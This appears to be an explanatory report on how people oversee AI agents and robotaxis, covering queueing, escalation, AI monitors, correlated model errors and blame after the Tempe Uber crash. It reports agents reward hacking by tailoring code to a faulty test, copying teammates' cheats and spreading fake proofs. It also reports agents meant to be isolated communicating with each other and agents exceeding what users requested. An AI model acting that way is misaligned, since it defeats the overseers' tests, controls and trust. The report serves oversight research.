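The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis. The city government must approve the use of remote officers, and the taxis must stay within designated areas. Taxis with less advanced automation need a safety officer on board, and buses need either a driver or a safety officer. All safety officers must be able to take control in an emergency.

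At this ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's would need 1,000 officers on duty if every vehicle were running. If each taxi made a single one-minute request per hour, each officer would be busy 5% of the time. That leaves a large reserve for emergencies, but it is expensive. AutocarMax's *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (October 2026), a column on a Chinese news site, described the ratio as still in force and as the industry's main bottleneck. It put safety officers at 38% of the average cost of a ride with Baidu's robotaxi service.

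Chinese companies report much higher ratios to investors. WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai reported 20, according to *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen. The article doesn't explain how these ratios fit with the limit of three. The companies may be counting different staff, or averaging across places with different rules. In Saudi Arabia, for example, WeRide has one operator for every three cars.

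Like a childcare ratio, China's limit ensures that enough people are present but does not determine who answers which request. How requests are assigned affects how long they wait.

### Separate queues or a shared queue

A standing assignment gives each overseer a separate queue, so Hana's alerts can pile up while Paul is idle. With a shared queue, Paul could take one of her alerts immediately.

Suppose requests take an average of one minute to handle and Hana is busy 70% of the time. If she works alone, requests wait an average of 2.3 minutes before she starts on them. If she and Paul share one queue and are each busy 70% of the time, the average wait falls to about one minute.

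| People sharing a queue, each busy 70% of the time | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 | 58 seconds |
| 3 | 33 seconds |
| 10 | 4 seconds |

These figures come from a standard queueing model. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate (Poisson arrivals) and that most take less than the average time to handle but a few take much longer (exponential service times). It also assumes that people answer requests in order of arrival, that everyone is equally fast and that no request disappears while waiting.

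If one person is busy a fraction ρ of the time, a new request finds an average of ρ / (1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, including any the person is already handling. Each of those needs an average of one more minute, so the average wait is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3, minutes at 70% and nine minutes at 90%. For two people, each busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait in minutes is ρ² / (1 − ρ²), which is 0.49 / 0.51, or 0.96, at 70%.

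Hana's requests would wait half as long if every request took exactly one minute, and longer if failures came in clusters. A shared queue gives much less protection against a citywide power cut, because everyone gets busy at the same time.

The model also leaves out the main advantage of a standing assignment, which is that Hana knows her own agents. If this knowledge reduced her average handling time from 60 seconds to 47, requests in her separate queue would wait no longer than those in the shared one. A company should therefore measure how much faster people handle familiar systems before it pools their work.

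### Putting a name on each request

Per-item assignment keeps the shared queue from becoming another shared inbox by giving every request to one named person. If Hana is free when an alert arrives, the software can assign it to her. If everyone is busy, it can assign the alert to the person with the fewest waiting, then move it if somebody else becomes free first, so that nobody sits idle while it waits. Meta's software similarly put one person's name on code reviews that programmers had assigned to a whole team.

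Giving alerts to Hana, Paul and Ines in turn would lose much of the benefit. Hana might get a difficult alert that takes 20 minutes, and her next one would wait behind it while Paul and Ines had nothing to do.

Per-item assignment loses some of the knowledge that comes with a standing assignment. Paul may not know that one of agent 17's suppliers changes banks every January, so he has to investigate a change that Hana would recognise. The software can reduce this problem by sending agent 17's alerts to someone else only when Hana is busy. It can also show whoever gets an alert what the agent did before and how colleagues responded.

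Patterns across several requests are harder to see. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing the gridlock could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car independently. In the invoice team, three agents might each change one supplier's bank account to one at the same small foreign bank. Ines, Paul and Hana could each review one change and find it plausible.

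Somebody therefore needs the separate job of looking across the requests. The team could name one person per shift to do this and keep that person out of the normal queue. Hana could also keep her standing assignment to review her agents' logs on Fridays, while urgent alerts go to whoever is available.

### Deadlines and a second person

A named person can still miss an alert, so companies often set an *acknowledgement deadline*, a time by which the person must confirm that they have taken the alert. If they don't, the software *escalates* the alert, sending it to a second person named in advance.

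For example, the software might send Hana an alert at 2:00. If she hasn't acknowledged it by 2:05, it goes to Ines, and if neither of them has by 2:10, it goes to their manager. As in a ship's handover, Hana should remain responsible for the alert until Ines accepts it.

The deadlines have to fit the possible damage. If an agent is deleting a database, even five minutes may be too long, so the software should pause the agent first and then look for a person.

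Acknowledging an alert doesn't resolve it, just as opening an alert didn't in the Houston hospital study. The team therefore needs another deadline for deciding what to do. If no one has decided by then, the alert escalates, even if Hana acknowledged it within seconds.

Alerts can also escalate when nobody has been careless. Suppose Hana acknowledges each alert only when she starts work on it. In the queueing example, 16% of her alerts would wait more than five minutes because she was busy with earlier ones. With two people sharing a queue, about 3% would. A manager who sees 16% of Hana's alerts escalate should check her workload before concluding that she isn't paying attention.

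Escalation works best if the second person has time to spare. If Ines is already busy 70% of the time, an alert that Hana couldn't get to may end up waiting in another queue. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. But Hana may become less careful if she knows that Ines will pick up whatever she misses. The team can discourage this by recording each escalation and discussing the reason with Hana.

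### Staying alert when little happens

Supervisors with spare capacity can miss things, because people find it hard to keep watching when nothing happens. In an experiment published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about one in six jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

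Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose track of a situation when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. A vehicle's problem can then go unnoticed for seconds or minutes. This may help explain why their estimate of how many vehicles one operator can supervise fell by 36% even when operators had to handle only the exceptions that automation left to them.

Better AI systems may make quiet shifts more common. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help one robot learning tasks such as handling a test tube, then estimated that an operator supervising ten would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. These figures are calculated from a single robot and do not measure how attentive the operator would be the rest of the time. By the fan-out estimate, the operator could take on many more robots, but would then know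 less about each one and have more of them waiting if they failed together.

Mackworth's participants only had to watch. In Cymek's simulated control room, where people had readings to verify, those working alone did not slacken over time. Hana might therefore do better with a specific task, such as opening one agent's log every half-hour and recording what it did, than with an instruction to watch the screen.

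Such checks also limit how many agents she can oversee in practice. An agent that fails without triggering an alert adds nothing to her queue, so neither fan-out nor her response times will reveal the failure. If she spends two hours a day reading logs, at two minutes each, she can read 60. That is enough to check each of ten agents six times a day, but each of 300 only once every five working days. With 300 agents, a fault that starts at a random moment will go unseen for an average of two and a half working days.

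## How supervising automated agents differs from supervising people

A manager with thirty employees can't read everything they write either. Managers cope partly because most employees ask for help when they need it, and because an employee who hides a mistake may be fired. Both are much less true of Hana's agents. In some ways her position is closer to Tom's at the nursery, since a three-year-old isn't held responsible for the consequences of wandering off.

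| | Employee | Child in care | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | One person's working day | One child in one place | Many actions a minute, day and night |
| Sanctions | Can lose pay, reputation or the job | Very limited, so the adult answers | Has no pay or job to lose |
| Asking for help | Usually, unless afraid of blame | When hurt or upset, but not when unaware of danger | When its training or software makes it stop |
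| Identity | The same person tomorrow | The same child tomorrow | The name can stay while the model changes |
| Errors | Mostly separate | Mostly separate, with some copying | Often shared with other copies of the model |

The largest practical difference is speed. Suppose each of Hana's ten agents takes one action every ten seconds. Together they take 300 actions while she is on the phone for five minutes. A clerk might finish one invoice in that time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the AI company that tried to stop programs on about two thousand pods, the units in which data centres run software. An automated check flagged the command before it ran. A human administrator could type the same command but might hesitate at such a large number, and a colleague might have time to object. Agents therefore need limits set in advance as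 well as a person supervising them.

Sanctions work on employees because employees want to keep what they could lose. Hana can disable agent 17, but this would be a repair rather than a punishment. A written mention of a penalty can still change what agents do. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026), agents could see that a teammate had broken a rule and that the system had accepted the result. Of these agents, 96% broke the rule too, compared with 68% when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Because they were told about the reversal as well as the penalty, the drop may only mean that breaking the rule no longer seemed to work. If an employee misdirects a payment, the employee and the manager can both be held accountable, but if an agent does, only people can be, much as adults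 answer for what a child does.

On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. But an agent, like a Waymo car, won't ask for help with a mistake if it hasn't detected any uncertainty.

Unlike an employee or a child, an agent may not be the same individual from one day to the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The company can replace any of these overnight and still list the agent as "agent 17" in the register. What Hana has learned about agent 17's normal behaviour may then be out of date.

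### One mistake under fifty overseers

Two agents running on the same model are much more likely than two clerks to misread the same invoice in the same way.

Suppose the company grows to 500 agents, all on one model, with fifty overseers each supervising ten. On any given day, each agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the company gets about five a day and rarely more than ten. If they are completely shared, it gets none on 99 days out of 100 and 500 on the remaining day. The average is the same, but on the bad day every overseer has ten agents' mistakes to correct and no colleague is free to help. Real agents fall between these extremes because they work with different instructions and documents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises this problem for financial institutions, where agents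 that each look acceptable alone could together exceed the risk an institution will tolerate.

A rarer mistake can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose an agent occasionally treats a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, as a bill. Each of the 50 overseers normally sees this about once in 50 working weeks, so the company has about one case a week. Then the provider updates the model and the mistake becomes ten times as common, so the company can expect ten cases in the first week. If they are spread randomly among the overseers, about 41 overseers see none, eight see one, and one sees two or more.

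An overseer who sees one case has little reason to suspect the model, because one of the fifty overseers sees a case in an ordinary week too. Each overseer who sees a case recovers the money, perhaps rewrites that agent's instructions, and moves on. Someone counting cases across all 500 agents would see ten instead of the usual one. If nothing had changed, a total that high would occur by chance only about once in nine million weeks.

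The company therefore needs a person assigned to the model, say Nadia, as well as an overseer for each agent. She needs every overseer to report mistakes in the same categories, and each agent's record has to list its model and version so that she knows which agents to compare. She also needs the power to return all 500 agents to the earlier version, because fifty overseers rewriting instructions separately would take longer and might produce fifty different fixes. Copies are easier to supervise than people in this respect, since Nadia can correct all of them with one change, while a manager who finds a common error among fifty clerks has to retrain each one.

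Nadia can't replace Hana, because Nadia doesn't know that one of agent 17's suppliers changes banks every January. But Nadia is also responsible for planned changes to the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that many businesses' risks may shift at once when a provider retires a widely used model. Someone has to test the new model before all 500 agents depend on it.

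Buying models from several companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, likewise found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and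 fell exactly together.

How worrying these figures are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. For example, a badly worded question may mislead any reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says evidence of shared failures in systems that organisations use is still limited.

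People also share errors, and can do so unintentionally. The pairs in Skitka's flying task followed the same faulty aid without agreeing to, and fifty clerks who learned the job from one bad manual would all repeat its mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore seems wrong to contrast agents with humans on the grounds that correlated human behaviour is always intentional. The difference is one of degree, and a change to a model reaches every copy much faster than a manual reaches every clerk.

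### What passes between agents

Suppose Hana's agent 17 changes a supplier's bank details and asks Ines's agent 4 to confirm them. Agent 4 opens the supplier's file, finds the details that agent 17 has just entered, and confirms them. Hana sees a change that a second agent has checked, while Ines sees a routine question answered correctly. Both agents followed their instructions, and neither overseer was responsible for noticing that the check was worthless.

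Assigning each agent to one overseer can leave nobody responsible for what passes between agents. If three overseers have ten agents each, 300 of the 435 possible pairs of agents are split between two overseers. With 500 agents and fifty overseers, 98% of pairs are split. Most pairs will never exchange anything, but the exchanges that do happen will often be between agents with different overseers.

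Vaid studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to make the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

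Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

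Models differed widely in how they responded to an accepted cheat in the record. A single one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If the company replaced the model that agent 17 runs on, that might change whether the agent copies its neighbours.

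Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Vaid also planted honest agents, and where they stayed silent, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If each overseer looked only at their own ten agents, the source of a new problem would often be an agent that someone else oversees.

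Employees also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission too, since they copied a cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But most copied it even when the record marked it as rejected, which suggests they were also learning a method that worked. A colleague's bad example doesn't always show the full method.

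The habit did not always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Restarting agents may therefore clear a bad habit, but it could also erase useful corrections. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the rates for invoice agents could be very different.

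Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Objections also do little good if nobody can act on them. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which one agent's trick for passing off fake proofs spread through a shared library and helped a group of agents clear 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, by warning others or filing complaints, but had no tools to stop it. An overseer who checked once an hour could easily have seen none of this until it was over.

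The company could deal with this by naming a person responsible for each place where agents share work, such as a common folder, a message queue or a record of finished tasks. That person would receive agents' warnings and could remove an entry or reverse an acceptance. For agents 17 and 4, they could also require any confirmation to use a source that agent 17 can't edit. The list of channels may be incomplete, though. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated.

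Supervision gets harder when agent 17 deals with a supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first case, the governing organisation can stop both agents. In the other two, Hana can stop only her own, so she needs the name of someone at the supplier who can stop theirs, though in an open environment there may be no such person.

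### Checking work that a machine has already done

Overseers often see an agent's work only after the agent has finished it, and they can go through the steps of checking it without taking in what they see.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

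The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which let Cymek and colleagues record where they looked. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working after the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it revealed, a pattern they call looking but not seeing. They did not measure mental effort directly, so this is an inference from the missed defects. The sample was also small, and the robot only appeared to inspect the boards. Still, a company that checked Hana's work by recording how long she kept each log open could overlook a similar loss of attention.

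People can be confident in an agent's work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the available checks did not catch. Participants knew they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed a defect and 10.8 on those where they fixed one. Programming experience helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

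An obvious failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most.

Approving actions one at a time has similar problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these excessive actions. Some of the actions they allowed were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of the group also let the agent read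 private messages. Another group set rules in advance for each type of action. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask first, but they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval and so was no longer checking each request. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

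An approval rate alone can't show whether people are reviewing an AI's proposals carefully. Hvizdalova tells ITPro that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the control is probably a rubber stamp, but a careful reviewer would also approve 99% if 99% of the proposals were good. The company therefore has to find out what reviewers do with the bad 1%. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers by replacing one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

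The testers worked in a special environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. People also seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual requests, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Part of that gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with. Even so, Hana may supervise better if agent 17 shows her one plan for a batch of payments instead of asking her about each step.

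Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, people were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Hana could similarly check every supplier whose details agent 17 changed and overlook one whose details it should have changed but didn't.

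### Who answers for an AI monitor

Because people can read so little of what agents do, companies increasingly use an *AI monitor*, a program that uses a model to decide which of the agents' actions to allow, block or show to a person. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment (937 of 1,053), far more than the testers refused. Anthropic was about to make the monitor its default setting and had an interest in a good result, but the gap between the monitor and the testers is very large.

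Having a person review the commands that the monitor let through would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A monitor also changes what Hana can be responsible for. If it shows her agent 17's request and she approves it, she is responsible for the approval, but if it lets the request through without alerting her, she isn't, because she had no chance to object. Somebody else must be responsible for what the monitor fails to flag, and unless the company names that person, nobody will be. If the company names Omar, he decides what the monitor looks for and when it alerts a person, and he has to know how much it misses.

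Reading a random sample of the allowed actions will not tell Omar how often the monitor misses dangerous ones. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 18. If Omar reads 100 of the allowed actions each day, he has about a 2% chance of seeing one of the two it missed, so on average he will find one roughly every 50 days. Planting harmless copies of dangerous requests, as airports do with images of weapons, works much faster. If he plants 100 and the monitor misses 11, he can estimate its miss rate for requests like those at about 11%, give or take 6 percentage points.

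Planted requests test the monitor only against the kinds of danger Omar has thought of. To find other kinds, he can review more of the actions that could do serious damage, such as changes to bank details, and fewer of the routine ones. He should also listen for trouble reported by outsiders. Wilczek, in ITPro, suggests watching for signs such as a rise in suppliers' queries. A supplier who phones about a missing payment may be the first to notice a change that the monitor allowed.

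Omar also has to choose the monitor's model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A monitor that shares agent 17's model may likewise fail to flag the payment of a credit note. A different model is a sensible choice, but accurate models share many errors anyway, so some checks should not depend on a model. For example, a simple rule could hold any payment to an account less than a week old.

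Blocking a bad action may not end its influence on other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record, and of the 172 agents that saw it, 59 cheated anyway. Omar and whoever is responsible for the record therefore need to agree on which of them removes rejected work. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing it stops the cheating from spreading.

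The agents that the monitor checks should not be Omar's, for the same reason that EU trading rules make the risk controller independent of the trader. If Hana set the monitor's threshold, she could raise it to get fewer alerts. If the monitor crashes, she will get no alerts, just as on a day when nothing goes wrong. Omar can have the monitor send a test alert every hour to a named person, who calls him if one doesn't arrive.

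## When the named person lacks control

The main objection to naming overseers is that people may blame the person on record for harm that he or she could not have prevented. If Omar's monitor lets a fraudulent payment through, his name is the first an investigator will find. He may have ignored a falling detection rate, or he may have asked for a better model in March and got no budget for it, but the register looks the same either way.

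### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system at the expense of the nearest operator, and it can arise without anyone planning it.

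One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored a recurring blockage also contributed to the accident.

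Aviation certification rules can help create a moral crumple zone because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation. The plane crashed within five minutes, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet the ones on this aircraft. By the certification standard, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which left only the crew to blame.

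Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. Nearly two years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had traced the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common moral crumple zones are.

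### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat, so she was clearly the person responsible for supervising the car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the operator's tasks. She had to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

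Until autumn 2017, two people had shared this work, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Vasquez had begun training for the second seat and switched to the single-operator role in late October. An operator working alone sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car to notice if she stopped watching.

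The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

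Camera footage shows that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, once for 26 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

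The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to address the complacency that reliable automation tends to produce. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

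Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had also cut the crew to one, which removed the colleague most likely to report her.

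Uber faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before, so it passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*, said the letter did not exonerate the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

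*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, records that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber had made a crash a matter of "when", not "if", by putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

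### What naming the operator achieved

Assigning one operator to the car made it clear afterwards who should have been watching. It did not make her watch.

Tempe is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked information they needed. Elish, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, asks whether Vasquez's role was reasonable, since people are bad at taking over from automation at short notice. Vasquez would probably have saved Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and should have expected that some of them would sometimes look away. Leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would have protected pedestrians whoever was in the seat.

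The focus on the operator drew attention away from the people who decided to remove the second operator and disable the brakes. Uber's head of operations for the project was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. No individual answered in court for either decision.

Yet these were among the main things Uber changed. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had two people in each car again, kept Volvo's braking on, and used a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It had also set up a separate safety department. Uber made these changes almost two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so the improvements did not depend on convicting her.

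### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The Tempe crash is an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. One group at Uber wrote the software, another set the number of operators and a third was supposed to check the recordings. Each could say that the crash would not have happened if another group had done its part.

The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the *responsibility gap*, in which there may be none. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. Holding either of them responsible then seems unfair, but there is nobody else to blame.

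Naming someone in advance partly solves both problems. If the company has to write down who oversees agent 17 and what that person may do, it has to decide who has the power to stop a payment, and it may discover before anything goes wrong that nobody does. Even if nobody can predict what a learning system will do next, the company can name who decides to run it, who gives it access to the bank details and who sets its limits.

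This works only if the company names people responsible for the decisions as well as the monitoring. Uber named an operator for each car, but this did not settle who would be responsible if one operator was not enough. Even when a company names people for both, part of Matthias's gap remains. If everyone took reasonable care and an agent still did something nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no individual deserves blame, although the company can still compensate the victim.

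### An overseer without a stop button

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which help show when it is fair to blame an overseer. On their account, an overseer is morally responsible if they have power over the outcome, adequate knowledge and self-control, and effective if they also have fitting intentions.

Suppose Hana sees that agent 17 has changed a supplier's bank details, but she has no button to stop the agent or the payment.

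| Condition | Vasquez in Tempe | Hana without a stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the outcome | Could brake and steer | Can only ask somebody else to act |
| Adequate knowledge | Trained, with a clear view, but no warning in time | Has read the alert and understands it |
| Self-control | Could look up, but had a monotonous task and no partner | Is awake and paying attention |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful, since she broke the phone rule | Wants to stop the payment |

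Hana meets three of the conditions, but she is neither effective nor morally responsible for the payment. Putting her name in the register can only oblige her to explain what happened. She may still have a smaller responsibility to call for help. If she has the number of an administrator who can stop the agent in time, she has some power over the outcome and ought to call. If the administrator never answers, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference.

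Having only an unattractive option is different from having no control. If Hana has a button that halts every agent in the company, pressing it may be expensive, but it works. She could then be responsible for not pressing it, though the company would have to tell her when it wants her to press it.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and a company can weaken each of them without removing the button. If the payment leaves three seconds after the alert, Hana can't press the button in time. If the company also rewards her for getting more invoices paid, she has a reason not to press it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making the work satisfying, although that won't stop someone with bad motives.

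People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software gave each person six, four, two or only one available action. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. But the one-action group did not hold the software's developer more responsible than the other groups did, so something like Matthias's gap appeared in their judgements.

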